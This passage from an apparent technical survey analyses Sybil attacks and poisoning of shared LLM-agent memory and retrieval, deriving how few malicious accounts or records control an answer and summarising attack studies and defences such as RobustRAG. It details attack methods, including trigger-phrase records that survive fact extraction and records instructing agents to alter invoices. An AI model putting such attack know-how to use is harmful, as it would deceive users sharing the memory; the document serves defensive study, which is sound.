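The analysis so far assumes that each account belongs to a different person. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) argued that a system can't enforce this in practice without a trusted authority to certify identities. A system can require each account to prove it has some resource, such as computing power, but an attacker with 100 times the resources of the weakest honest user can then run 100 accounts. The system also has to test all accounts at the same time. Otherwise, an attacker can use the same computer to pass the tests one after another and create an unlimited number of accounts.

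According to Douceur, if a system tolerates a given share of malicious accounts and each attacker can run 100 accounts, it tolerates one hundredth of that share of malicious people. A tolerance of 1% of accounts then means tolerating one malicious person in 10,000.

It therefore makes sense to restate a breakdown point as the cost of the accounts an attacker would need to reach it. With H honest accounts, an attacker who wants a share ε of all accounts has to add Hε/(1 − ε) accounts. The table shows the cost for 10,000 honest accounts at two invented prices, $1 for a throwaway account and $50 for one with some identity check. The 0.3% row roughly corresponds to the breakdown point of the imaginary agent that 30 accounts could control.

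| Breakdown point | Accounts to add | At $1 each | At $50 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 31 | $31 | $1,550 |
| 1% | 102 | $102 | $5,100 |
| 10% | 1,112 | $1,112 | $55,600 |
| 50% | 10,000 | $10,000 | $500,000 |

Whether an attack is worthwhile depends on how much the attacker would earn from control. If accounts cost $1 each, even tolerating the theoretical maximum of one half malicious contributors might not deter someone who wants thousands of companies to install his software. An operator can raise the cost of an attack by improving the aggregation rule or making accounts more expensive, and the two effects multiply.

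The table is also too optimistic for most questions, because it assumes that all 10,000 honest users have something to say about each one. *DSybil* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2009) notes that in recommendation systems perhaps 1% or 0.1% of honest users vote on a given item. If 1% of our users have encountered the upload problem, the attacker competes with 100 people and needs 101 accounts for a majority.

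It is difficult to stop one person from opening many accounts. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil accounts completely. But someone has to check by hand or in person that nobody gets two certificates, and the authority has to find and revoke stolen ones. Yu and colleagues list problems with simpler checks: asking for credit cards or passports raises privacy concerns and scares users away, text-message checks fail against anyone with cheap phone accounts, and fees undermine what made open systems popular.

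### Vouching

A system could let existing users vouch for new accounts or individual records. Douceur showed that if a fixed number of accepted accounts can admit a new account by vouching for it, then that number of attackers can admit as many fake accounts as they like. The number of attackers needed to defeat this defence therefore doesn't grow with the number of users.

Some defences limit this by looking at the social network between users, assuming that an attacker who can create fake accounts still can't make honest users befriend them. At best, they limit fake accounts to roughly the number of links between honest users and the attacker. Yu and colleagues considered this too weak for recommendations. Suppose each user has ten links and the attacker takes over ten of our 10,000 accounts. He gets about 100 links and so about 100 fake accounts, as many as there are honest users who know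 about the upload problem.

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies vouching to the records in a shared agent memory. Each account can endorse a record once, and a record with enough endorsements becomes available to everyone without further checks. Suppose the quorum is ten and each honest reviewer catches a poisoned record 70% of the time. With four malicious endorsements, six honest reviewers must all miss the poison, which has a probability of 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%. With nine, only one honest reviewer must miss it, and the probability is 30%. With ten, the attackers can meet the quorum by themselves. Ten malicious accounts among 10,000 is a breakdown point of 0.1%, which falls as the community grows unless the quorum grows too.

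An honest reviewer who rejects the record can send it to a panel of later users, which gives some extra protection. In simulations of a 120-user community, Jiang and colleagues found that raising the quorum from 3 to 14 cut their bound on the risk by a factor of 58, while each user had to approve only 0.64 more items on average. But they fixed the reviewers' accuracy in advance and left open how well real reviewers would do against poison tuned to fool them. Reviewers who make the same mistakes also provide less protection than the same number of independent reviewers, which is a concern if they are all copies of one language model.

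A stricter rule ignores agreement among ordinary users. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) lets untrusted information drive a consequential action only if at least two independent trusted parties, such as a company registry and a bank, confirm it, or if the user authorises that specific action. This prevents an attacker from gaining influence by adding Sybil accounts, but it also disregards agreement among honest users, which defeats much of the purpose of pooling memory. Louck's analysis excludes memory shared between agents, so it doesn't establish that the rule works there.

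### Reputation and limits on influence

An operator can also base a contributor's influence on their record of being right. In 2007, Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami designed the Influence Limiter to do this for recommendation systems. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) summarises the method. Whenever someone rates an item, the system records how much the rating changed the prediction for a target user. Once the target user rates the item, the system can check whether that change made the prediction better or worse. A contributor can never do more harm than the good they have done so far plus a small starting allowance.

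Suppose the operator accepts one unit of total damage and wants protection against 1,000 fake accounts. Each account starts with an allowance of 0.001 units. If one of them earns half a unit of credit by giving good ratings, it can later do 0.501 units of harm, so its net damage is 0.001. All 1,000 together can do at most one unit of net damage. This limit holds whatever share of the contributors is honest, even if most are attackers.

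The system also ignores most of what honest newcomers say at first. The information lost per honest contributor grows with the logarithm of the number of fake accounts, so going from 1,000 fake accounts to a million only doubles the loss. Resnick and Sami proved that some loss of this order is unavoidable. They also proved that a system robust to an unlimited number of fake accounts would have to ignore honest contributors completely, so the price of an account still matters even with a perfect reputation system.

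The method has to learn afterwards whether a contribution was good. A user notices when an upload still fails, but may never notice that a recommended package leaks his files. The method also has to weight damage by the stakes. Otherwise an attacker can gain credit on hundreds of trivial questions and use it on one that matters. The guarantee covers only the immediate effect of each rating, not how it might distort later predictions.

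DSybil relies on similar feedback but takes advantage of the few honest users who vote on a great many items. A user receives at most on the order of D log M bad recommendations, where M is the largest number of fake accounts voting on any one item, and D is the smallest number of honest users whose votes cover a large part, say 60%, of the good items. DSybil gives voters more trust only when the ones it already trusts aren't helping enough, so an attacker can't build up trust by agreeing with everyone else.

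Using a year of data from the news site Digg, Yu and colleagues calculated that about 12% of recommendations would be bad even with 10 billion fake voters per item and an average of 1,239 honest ones. The figure fell to 4% if the user had been on the system for a month before the attack. These results depend on items being simply good or bad and on users staying long enough to give plenty of feedback. They also depend on prolific honest users, whom a strict cap on records would silence, so adding a cap may weaken the reputation system.

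Simpler trust scores for agents are far less reassuring. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a memory that lowers an agent's score when the agent writes contradictory or suspicious records, and blocks it from writing when its score is below 0.3. In one test, an agent behaved well for 100 operations and then turned malicious for another 100, and its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249. If each false record counted equally against the agent, it would have written roughly three quarters of them before being blocked. New agents in the test started at 0.667, so a blocked attacker could come back under a new name.

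### Anonymity

Caps and reputations both require the system to know which records came from the same person, and some systems deliberately remove that information. *UnlinkableDFL* (Feng, Grübl and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which participants jointly train a model without a central server. The system cuts each model update into fragments, encrypts them, and passes them through other participants with random delays, so recipients combine the fragments without knowing who sent them. This protects people whose updates might reveal something about their data, but it also prevents the system from building a reputation for each sender.

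Some defences still work when contributors are anonymous. Feng and colleagues' system can discard fragments that look too different from the rest, and they report that it withstood malicious updates in stress tests. But it can't detect that 50 moderately odd fragments all came from the same source, which is the information that made batches useful above. A stable pseudonym would be enough to enforce a cap, since the operator can count a user's contributions without knowing their real name. However, it would also link everything that user has contributed, which may be enough to identify someone who uses an agent all day.

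### When attackers outnumber honest users

If accounts cost little to create, attackers may well control more than half of them. No rule can then find the right answer from the records alone, but a rule may still narrow it down. Suppose 2,000 honest users report that uploads need a timeout of about 30 seconds, while 8,000 malicious accounts split into four equal groups that report about 60, 90, 300 and 3,000 seconds. The data doesn't show which group is honest, but an operator can still list the five candidates and know that one is about right.

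This is called list-decodable learning. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) proved in *Learning from Untrusted Data* that it works much more generally, including for averages of long lists of numbers such as embeddings. If a share α of the data is honest, their method returns a short list of estimates, at least one of which is within about σ/√α of the truth, where σ measures the spread of the honest data. It works because malicious data can't shift an estimate far if they resemble the honest data, and otherwise they form a separate cluster that becomes another entry on the list.

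The operator can then use a small set of trusted records to pick out the right entry. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model. The number of trusted records needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, because each additional one sharply reduces the chance that a wrong candidate still looks best. A handful of tests by the operator's staff could be enough to choose between the five timeouts, even though 80% of the accounts are malicious. Staff-written entries, like those Mozilla.ai launched its commons with, could serve the same purpose.

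Accuracy still falls as the honest share shrinks. At α = 20% the error bound is about 2.2 times the honest spread, and at 1% it is ten times the spread, with at least 100 candidates to choose from. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms produced only rough lists and that their errors carried over to estimates made with trusted data. But reducing 10,000 honest users to a 1% share would take 990,000 fake accounts, so the price of an account helps limit this attack too.

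The trusted records must also come from the same distribution as the honest ones. If the staff test uploads only from their own office, they will pick the wrong timeout for users behind the unusual firewall. Some candidates are also much harder to check than others. Anyone can find out in a minute whether a timeout of 30 seconds works, but a malicious software package might behave perfectly throughout the test.

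## Retrieval lets a few records outweigh a large pool

The median of 100,000 records can withstand 49,999 false ones. An agent that uses top-k retrieval has no such protection. It reads only the k records closest to the query, so an attacker needs to corrupt just those k.

### How many records it takes

Let r be the number of poisoned records the model must read before it does what the attacker wants. If the model follows the majority of the k records it reads, r is ⌊k/2⌋ + 1, which is 3 for k = 5. If it follows any record it reads, r is 1.

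Suppose g honest records match the query better than the attacker's m records do, and all other honest records match it worse. Retrieval takes the g honest records first and gives the remaining k − g places to poisoned ones, as far as they go. The model therefore reads min(m, k − g) poisoned records. The attacker succeeds if

m ≥ r and g ≤ k − r

With k = 5 and a model that follows the majority, the attacker needs three records, and no more than two honest records can rank above them. In the running example, three records are 0.003% of the pool. If each account can write only one record on the topic, the attacker needs three accounts, or 0.03% of users. If each account can write ten, one account is enough, so a per-user cap protects a query only if it also limits how many records each user can write on a topic.

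The condition on g means that honest users can protect one another's queries. Three honest records that the attacker can't outrank protect a query from a majority attack, however many records he writes. If a single malicious record is enough to sway the model, the query needs five such honest records.

Retrieving more records (a larger k) can either hinder or help the attacker. If his records rank first, he has to write more of them to make up a majority of those retrieved, 26 when k = 50. If they rank behind honest ones, a larger k can include records that a smaller k would have left out.

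### When a larger pool helps

Let h be the number of honest records that are relevant to the query and contradict the attacker. If h is small, some of the k places go to records about other things, which don't contradict the attacker. With one honest record on the topic and k = 5, two poisoned records outnumber it. An attacker whose records rank first therefore needs only min(r, h + 1) of them.

An attacker who can't outrank honest users has a harder task. If his records match the query only as well as theirs, retrieval in effect draws k records at random from the h + m on the topic. The table shows how many poisoned records he needs in that case for at least an even chance of success when k = 5.

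| Honest records on the topic | His records rank first, model follows the majority | His records rank at random, model follows the majority | His records rank at random, model follows any one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 3 | 100 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1,000 | 149 |

The table doesn't include the size of the pool because size alone doesn't change how many records an attacker needs. Suppose 100 honest records deal with stalled uploads, and the pool grows from 100,000 records to a million without adding any on that topic. The attacker still needs the same number of records, but they now make up a tenth of their former share of the pool. Growth helps only if it adds honest records on the same topic, and then mainly against an attacker who can't write records that rank first. Rare topics are the most vulnerable because they have few honest records. An agent might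 hold thousands of records about passwords and only one about an obscure firewall setting.

More honest records on a topic make it somewhat harder for a malicious record to rank first, because the best honest match gets closer to the query. That distance shrinks slowly in a space with many dimensions. If the records are evenly spread and can differ in ten independent ways, halving the distance from a query to its nearest honest record takes about 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many records.

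Users phrase the same problem in many ways, so three records that rank first for one phrasing may not be retrieved for another. If the queries an attacker wants to control fall into 20 separate clusters, he needs about 60 records, which is still only 0.06% of the pool.

### One record or a majority

The first well-known measurements came from document stores, before shared agent memories were common. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) attacked systems in which a language model answers questions from retrieved passages. For each question, they chose a false answer and added five texts to a database of 2,681,468 clean ones. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the model gave the false answer 97% of the time. The simulated attacker couldn't read the database or query the model or the retriever.

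Five texts are about 0.0002% of that database. Zou and colleagues identify two conditions for a poisoned text to work: the retriever must fetch it, and the model must give the target answer after reading it. The other two and a half million texts could only have interfered with retrieval, and few of them were about the question. But the attack needed five new texts for each question, so controlling the answers to 1,000 questions would take 5,000 texts.

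Whether the attacker needs a majority seems to depend on what the poisoned record contains. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that attacks like PoisonedRAG work only when more of the retrieved texts are poisoned than contain the correct answer. This fits the h + 1 in the derivation above, where the attacker has to outnumber only the records that contradict the poisoned ones.

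In contrast, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *MemPoison: Uncovering Persistent Memory Threats and Structural Blind Spots in LLM Agents* that one directly harmful record was enough once the agent retrieved it. The two findings are compatible. A false answer to a factual question competes with records of the true answer. But if a record contains an instruction to copy a certain address on every invoice, probably no honest user has written a record with the opposite instruction. In that case h is 0, and one malicious record is a majority of the relevant records.

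Gao and colleagues also tested attacks that split the harm over several records, each harmless alone. These attacks rarely worked when the agent retrieved one record, but succeeded much more often once it retrieved about two. The agent did its ordinary tasks very poorly with no retrieval, but about equally well whether it retrieved one record or more. In that benchmark, retrieving a second record added risk without improving accuracy. For an agent that must combine several past cases, retrieving fewer records would reduce the risk but could also reduce accuracy.

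### Attacks by ordinary users

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MINJA, the attack mentioned earlier that uses ordinary queries. It is designed for agents whose users share one memory. The attacker picks a victim, such as a patient or a product, and tries to make the agent treat queries about that victim as queries about something else. If the attack succeeds on a medical agent, the agent answers a question about one patient with another patient's data.

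The tests covered agents for online shopping, medical records and multiple-choice questions, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. For each victim, the attacker sent 10 or 15 queries, mixed at random with 30 or 50 honest ones. The agents retrieved three to five records at a time. On average, 98.2% of the attack queries left a malicious record in memory, and 76.8% of later queries about the victim produced the attacker's result. The second figure ranged from 57.0% on MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, to 98.9% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o.

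Attack queries made up about a quarter of the traffic in these tests, a far larger contamination fraction than 0.003%, but the pool was so small that the number of attack queries is more useful than their share. Fifteen were enough, and two accounts could send that many if each may contribute ten records. A more serious limitation of the tests is that the honest queries never mentioned the victim, so the attacker had almost no honest records on his topic to compete with. This is the easiest case in the derivation.

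Dong and colleagues then varied the number of honest queries while keeping the attack the same size:

| Honest queries | Medical agent, MIMIC-III | Medical agent, eICU | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68.9% | 95.6% | 98.9% |
| 50 | 61.1% | 87.8% | 97.8% |
| 75 | 44.4% | 82.2% | 96.7% |
| 100 | 31.1% | 88.9% | 97.8% |

Quadrupling the number of honest records cut the attack's success by more than half on MIMIC-III but barely changed it for the shopping agent. Dong and colleagues suggest this is because MIMIC-III queries are short and similar across patients, so a record about one patient can outrank a poisoned record about another, even though it is irrelevant to the victim. On eICU, another hospital database, the attack swapped medications instead of patients, and unrelated records interfered much less. Whether an honest record competes with a poisoned one therefore depends on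 how the retriever measures similarity, which can differ from how a person would judge the topic.

One attack can also make another less effective. When an earlier attack on a different victim had poisoned the memory, success fell from 50% to 30% on MIMIC-III and from 86.7% to 70% on eICU. These figures come from one victim in each database and 30 test queries, so the drop on MIMIC-III was six queries. An operator can't rely on this effect anyway, because attackers who want the same result would help each other.

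### A replication with honest records in place

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026), Sunil, Sinha and colleagues repeated the attack on a medical-records agent with smaller models. The attacker sent two queries, and the agent retrieved three memories. The researchers tried 50 wordings of the attack, first on an empty memory and then on one with six earlier memories, two of them about the victim. With the six memories, the attack's success rate fell from 62% to 6.67% for GPT-4o-mini and from 52.94% to 0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

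The two models resisted at different stages. GPT-4o-mini wrote 26.67% of the malicious records instead of 100%. Llama still stored almost all of them but didn't act on them. GPT-4o-mini's result is safer for an operator, because a stored record can still do harm if the retrieval settings change.

Sunil and colleagues found exactly this when they let the agent retrieve more memories, now with four attack queries:

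| Memories retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

At k = 3, honest memories outranked the poisoned ones and took most of the places. At k = 10, there is room for all six earlier memories and four attack records, so ranking offers much less protection. Both models still usually gave the right answer, although the attacker's four records may have outnumbered the two honest ones about the patient. A majority among the relevant records therefore does not guarantee that the attack succeeds, at least with an attack this small on these models.

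The experiment covers only one pair of patients, one test question and two small models. The agent compared queries by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Under that measure, honest queries that name only the victim tend to rank above attack queries that also name someone else. An embedding might rank them differently.

The two studies don't really conflict. Dong and colleagues tested 10 or 15 attack queries against honest records that never mentioned the victim, whereas Sunil and colleagues tested two against a memory with records that did mention the victim. Both found that honest records weaken the attack when the retriever scores them as similar. The disagreement is over real hospitals, where Sunil and colleagues argue that a system with millions of records would be very hard to attack. That follows only if enough of those records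 concern the targeted patient. A hospital with a million stored queries may have just one or two about a patient who arrived yesterday.

### A single interaction

An attacker may not need even two queries. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InjecMEM*, allowed him one interaction and aimed at whole subjects, such as health or finance, instead of a named victim. They tested it on two memory systems, with Qwen2.5-7B as the main model:

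| Memory system | Poisoned record retrieved | Attack succeeds if retrieved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryOS | 46.5% | 76.6% | 35.6% |
| MemGPT | 37.2% | 48.6% | 18.1% |

The attack's main obstacle on both systems was getting the poisoned record retrieved, because queries about health vary so much. Retrieval also became less likely over time. On MemoryOS, the agent retrieved the record for 61.4% of first health queries after the attack, but for an average of only 35.4% over the first 50. The agent stored each of those queries too, so every honest conversation about health added another record that could be retrieved instead. When an ordinary paragraph about health carried the attack, retrieval fell further, from 58.1% to 8.8%.

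These figures are for an attacker with full access to the model's weights. When Tian and colleagues tried an attack prepared for the 7B model on 3B and 14B models from the same family, it never succeeded. Preparing it on two models from the family at once raised success to 36.8% and 64.2%, but attacks on other families' models still mostly needed access to those models. An agent built on a closed model is probably safer from this method than one built on a popular open model.

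### Choosing what to store

Both MINJA and InjecMEM work best when the system stores what users write more or less verbatim. Many newer systems instead have a language model extract the important facts and rewrite them. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches with 2,000 honest entries already in memory. (Despite the name, this is a different paper from the one by Gao and colleagues.) With plain storage, MINJA succeeded on 45% of queries to a personal agent, 6% to a medical agent and 29% to a financial agent. With Mem0, a widely used system that extracts facts, the rates were 3%, 3% and 14%.

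Extraction helps because it drops or breaks up whatever the attack depends on, but an attack designed to survive it does far better. Wang and colleagues built one that uses a single record and takes effect only when a query contains a phrase the attacker chose. It succeeded on 77% to 95% of such queries across the three agents and three selective memory systems. The agent still retrieved the poisoned record more than 95% of the time as honest records grew from 1,000 to 7,000. The derivation predicts this, because honest users don't write the phrase, so their new records don't compete with the poisoned one. The attacker still has to get the phrase into another user's query, for example through a document that user asks the agent to read.

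The choice of model matters more when the model also decides what to store. When Claude Opus 4.6 only answered and a separate system handled the memory, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. In Hermes, an open-source agent that lets the model choose what to remember, the attack succeeded 12% of the time with Claude, 71% with GPT-5.4, and 100% with several other models. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but the agent with Claude stored only 20% of the attempts, which accounts for most of the gap. Claude seems to have been much better at refusing to remember a suspicious claim than at ignoring it once it was in memory.

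Explicit filters have a mixed record. Sunil and colleagues had a model assign each candidate memory a trust score. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 candidates, which kept out poisoned entries but left the memory empty. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, including 54 poisoned ones, all of which received the maximum score. When Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag risky queries, it caught 123 of 135 attacks on the medical agent with MIMIC-III, but also flagged 34 of 50 honest queries. On the shopping agent, it flagged no honest queries but missed more than half the attacks.

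*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) notes that one earlier attack had to store the same text hundreds of times, so simple deduplication would stop it. The paper's own attack didn't rely on repetition. Across five memory systems and four models, about 98% of attempts got into memory and about 60% later changed the agent's behaviour. These figures are for personal assistants that read poisoned emails, not for agents sharing a memory pool.

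Deduplication can also help an attacker in a shared pool. Suppose 100 honest users report that a longer timeout fixes stalled uploads, and the system merges their nearly identical reports into one record. An attacker can then outnumber that record with two false ones, worded differently enough to avoid being merged. Without deduplication, the attacker would need about 100 false records, unless they ranked first. The system can avoid this by storing how many accounts support each merged record and showing the model that count, although an attacker with many accounts can inflate it.

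### Choosing what to read

Plain top-k retrieval always returns k memories, however poor the matches. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested this with poisoned memories meant to change an agent's actions. For queries far from the attacker's subject, similarity search still returned the poisoned memory 98% to 99% of the time, whether it fetched 5 memories or 15. An agent that judged relevance itself returned it 13% to 19% of the time for those queries, but 94% to 98% of the time for queries close to the attacker's subject. Better relevance judgement limits how far an attack spreads but does little to protect the users it targets.

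Some agents skip retrieval and load their memory into every session. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared Hermes, which does this, with OpenClaw, which searches its memory only when the model decides to. The paper's benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases in six classes of attack, with poison arriving through web pages, emails and other outside content. Both agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

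Attacks got into OpenClaw's memory 34.25% of the time and into Hermes's 66.67% of the time. Once stored, they influenced a later session 17.40% of the time on OpenClaw and 64.70% on Hermes. If each class of attack counts equally, about 5% of attempts succeeded at both stages on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes. The gap was widest for false facts that looked like ordinary knowledge, which OpenClaw stored 8.33% of the time and Hermes 64.50%.

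Dash and colleagues explicitly excluded memory shared by several users, so these rates don't measure how many malicious users an agent can tolerate. The reasons for the gap would still apply to a shared pool. An agent that stores more gives each attacker a better chance of placing a record. If the agent also loads every record, the records don't compete for places, so a poisoned one no longer has to match the query.

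### Dilution over a long history

Most of these experiments test the memory soon after attacking it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed the effects over many sessions. Its benchmark contains 155 sequences of up to 60 sessions each, with tasks such as banking, travel and office work. The poison arrives in one tool result in one session, so the attacker needs no account. The agent then carries on with honest tasks.

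With GPT-5.6-Luna, a model from 2026, simple attacks affected between 8% and 21% of later tasks, depending on which of five memory systems the agent used. Attacks tuned to each memory system affected between 9% and 46%. Letta ranked in the middle against simple attacks but was the most affected by tuned ones, so testing with simple attacks would have been a poor way to choose between the systems.

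Yang and colleagues then filled the memory with about 50 earlier conversations before the tasks began. With these in place, attacks affected at most 5.3% of later tasks. On Letta, the agent retrieved poison for 7.94% of tasks instead of 55.66%, and no later task was affected. The conversations had nothing to do with the tasks, so this result seems at odds with the argument that unrelated records don't protect a query. The likely explanation is that the poison was meant to affect many different tasks and matched most of them only loosely. Loosely related honest records could then outrank it, as records about other patients did on MIMIC-III. Filling the memory this way would weaken an attack less if the poison were written for one narrow query.

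Low rates per task can still add up. With the Memora memory system, the attack affected 5.3% of later tasks, but 45% of sequences contained at least one affected task. An agent that serves thousands of people would show the attacker's behaviour to some of them nearly every day, even if each person rarely saw it.

Poisoned records also multiplied, because an agent that acted on one sometimes stored what it had done as a new poisoned record. In tests with tuned attacks on the A-MEM system, 63% of the sessions that retrieved poison retrieved at least one record created this way. A single record can therefore grow into a local majority through honest users' sessions.

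### A formula for one query

The derivation gives a tolerance for plain retrieval that an operator can calculate for each topic. Let c be the number of records each account may write on the topic. If the attacker's records can outrank honest ones and the model follows the majority, the smallest number of malicious accounts that control the answer is

a* = ⌈min(⌊k/2⌋ + 1, h + 1) / c⌉

If the attacker's records rank no better than honest ones, he needs about h records for an even chance, so a* is about h/c. With k = 5, c = 1 and 100 honest records on the topic, the two cases give 3 and 100 accounts. With 10,000 users, the agent can therefore tolerate between 0.03% and 1% of them being malicious for that query, depending on how well the attacker can predict what people will ask. PoisonedRAG suggests that an attacker who knows the question can get close to the lower figure.

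The formula also shows that raising k above 2h adds no protection, because the attacker still needs only h + 1 records and the extra places go to irrelevant records. If a topic has two honest records, for example, retrieving more than four doesn't help. One false record is enough at any k when a topic has no honest records, as with a software package released that morning.

Two assumptions behind these numbers make the agent look weaker than it is. First, the formula assumes that every attempt to write a record succeeds. Mem0 stored the simple attacks in MemoryDojo only 61% of the time, so placing three records in Mem0 would take about five attempts. Second, the formula assumes that the attacker targets one narrow cluster of queries. He would need a separate set of records for each additional cluster.

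Other assumptions make it look stronger. The formula assumes that honest records are correct and stay in the pool, and that no new records are derived from poisoned ones. It also assumes that the model weighs relevant records equally and follows the majority, which real models don't do reliably. They sometimes resist four poisoned records, as in the replication of MINJA, and sometimes follow one that several honest records contradict. Plain retrieval doesn't enforce a majority, but RobustRAG and its successors are designed to stop a minority of the retrieved records from deciding the answer.

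## Combining retrieved records so that a minority cannot decide the answer

When an agent puts ten retrieved records into one prompt, nothing limits how much any one of them can affect the answer. A language model interprets each record in light of the others, which is usually helpful. If one record explains that an update in March changed the upload settings, the model should put less trust in older records. A false record planted by an attacker can discredit nine true ones in the same way. Because the answer can depend on the ten records in any way, nobody can prove that the true ones will outweigh the false one.

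In practice, a minority of malicious records can often decide the answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, placed one malicious text among the ten web passages retrieved for each of 100 questions from RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news. Under one attack, Llama-2-7B gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 61% to 1%.

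### Answering from each record separately

RobustRAG, a defence against poisoned records, divides the k retrieved records into groups, by default with one record in each. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from retrieved text.) The model answers the question separately for each group, or replies "I don't know" if the group doesn't help. A poisoned record can then corrupt only its own group's answer, and the system has to combine the answers in a way that limits the effect of corrupted ones.

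A majority vote is enough for multiple-choice questions. Free text is harder, because "raise the timeout" and "the time limit is too short" are the same advice in different words. RobustRAG has two methods for handling free text.

One method extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. A poisoned answer can therefore add only one to a keyword's count, however often it repeats the word. The system then drops the rare keywords, and the model answers the question again using only those that remain.

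The other method combines the answers while the model is writing them. Before writing each token, a model gives every possible next token a probability. RobustRAG computes these probabilities separately for each group, adds them up for each token and compares the two highest totals. A corrupted group can add at most 1 to any total. If the leading token is far enough ahead, the system uses it. Otherwise it uses the token that the model would choose without any records, a choice the attacker can't influence.

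### Working out a certificate

A certificate is a proof that the system will correctly answer a particular question with a known right answer, no matter what an attacker writes in up to j of the k retrieved records. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the system and can place the malicious records at any rank.

Majority voting is the easiest case. Suppose the agent retrieves ten honest records about a stalled upload. Seven support the correct answer, "raise the timeout", and three support "renew the access token". Each poisoned record replaces the lowest-ranked honest one. If the two lowest-ranked records both support the timeout, one poisoned record can only change the vote to 6 to 4, so the answer is certified against one poisoned record. Two poisoned records can produce a 5–5 tie, so the answer is not certified against two.

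In general, the lead among the remaining honest answers must exceed j. If all ten honest records agreed, the certificate would hold for up to four poisoned records.

For short answers, RobustRAG's keyword method keeps a keyword if it appears in at least 20% of the answers or in at least three answers, whichever is lower. If all ten records produce an answer, the threshold is two answers. The table shows what happens to a keyword depending on how many honest answers contain it. The last row uses the stricter rule that Xiang and colleagues chose for long answers, 40% or four answers.

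| Poisoned records | Answers needed | Always kept | Attacker decides | Never kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 or more | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 or more | 0 or 1 | none |
| 2 | 4 | 4 or more | 2 or 3 | 0 or 1 |

With one poisoned record, the attacker can't introduce a new keyword and can only decide whether keywords that appear in only one honest answer survive. If there are three such keywords, they can survive in eight combinations. The certification procedure has the model answer from each combination and takes the worst result, so the certificate holds if all eight answers are correct. With two poisoned records and the same threshold, the attacker can insert any keyword by putting it in both. The stricter threshold prevents this, but it also drops true keywords that appear in only three answers.

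Records that lead to "I don't know" lower the threshold. If only four honest records and one poisoned record produce answers, the threshold is 20% of five, or one answer, so the attacker's keyword passes. Under the default rule, a certificate against one poisoned record therefore needs at least five honest records that produce an answer.

The procedure starts from clean records and the right answer, so operators can use it to test a system in advance but not to check a live query. In a live majority vote, they can check the winning answer's lead. If it leads by more than j votes and at most j records are malicious, it would still lead without the malicious votes, so it is also the most common answer among the honest records.

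### How much RobustRAG can certify

On RealtimeQA with the model Mistral-7B, the keyword method answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. With one poisoned record among ten, Xiang and colleagues could certify 38% of the keyword method's answers, while ordinary retrieval has no certificates. On multiple-choice questions from the same source, voting answered 81% correctly without an attack, and 71% could be certified.

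Against two known attacks, the keyword method still got 72% of the questions right, and the attacker's answer appeared 15% of the time. Accuracy under the worst possible attack is therefore between 38% and 72%, and the gap between 71% and 38% doesn't mean that a third of the answers are easy to change.

A certificate is possible only if the honest records that address the question outnumber the malicious ones. Certified accuracy fell to zero once five of the ten records were malicious, but three malicious records are enough to prevent certification when only three honest records address the question.

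Larger groups give the model more records to draw on for each answer. With Mistral-7B, the token-by-token method lost seven points of accuracy on RealtimeQA with one record per group, and none with three. But ten records make only four groups of up to three, so one poisoned record corrupts a quarter of the answers instead of a tenth.

### Removing suspicious records

Several later defences try to remove poisoned records and then let the model read the rest together. This preserves more information, but if the defence misses a poisoned record, the model reads it alongside the others, as in ordinary retrieval. RobustRAG limits the effect of a poisoned record without having to identify it.

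In *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), the main model first answers from each record separately. A smaller model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system finds the largest set of records whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked records. The main model then answers from the chosen set.

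Shen and colleagues' theorem allows up to a fifth of the records to be malicious. If the contradiction checker is accurate enough, the chance that any malicious record survives falls exponentially as k grows. With two malicious records among ten, the checker would have to wrongly flag fewer than about 6% of honest pairs as contradictory. The checker they used misjudges about 9% of the examples in a standard test, so it may not meet this condition, although some of those mistakes would be harmless here. With a perfect checker, the method would keep exactly the honest records whenever they were a majority. They report that the method resists attacks better than earlier ones and does particularly well on long answers.

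Breaking ties by rank makes less sense for a shared memory than for web search. Search engines have spent decades fighting manipulation, but in a shared memory an attacker who can predict the query can often rank first. Xiang and colleagues treat rank as unreliable for this reason. The tie-breaking method also assumes that a malicious answer contradicts the honest ones. A record that agrees about the timeout but also recommends installing a certain package may not contradict them, so the method would probably keep it.

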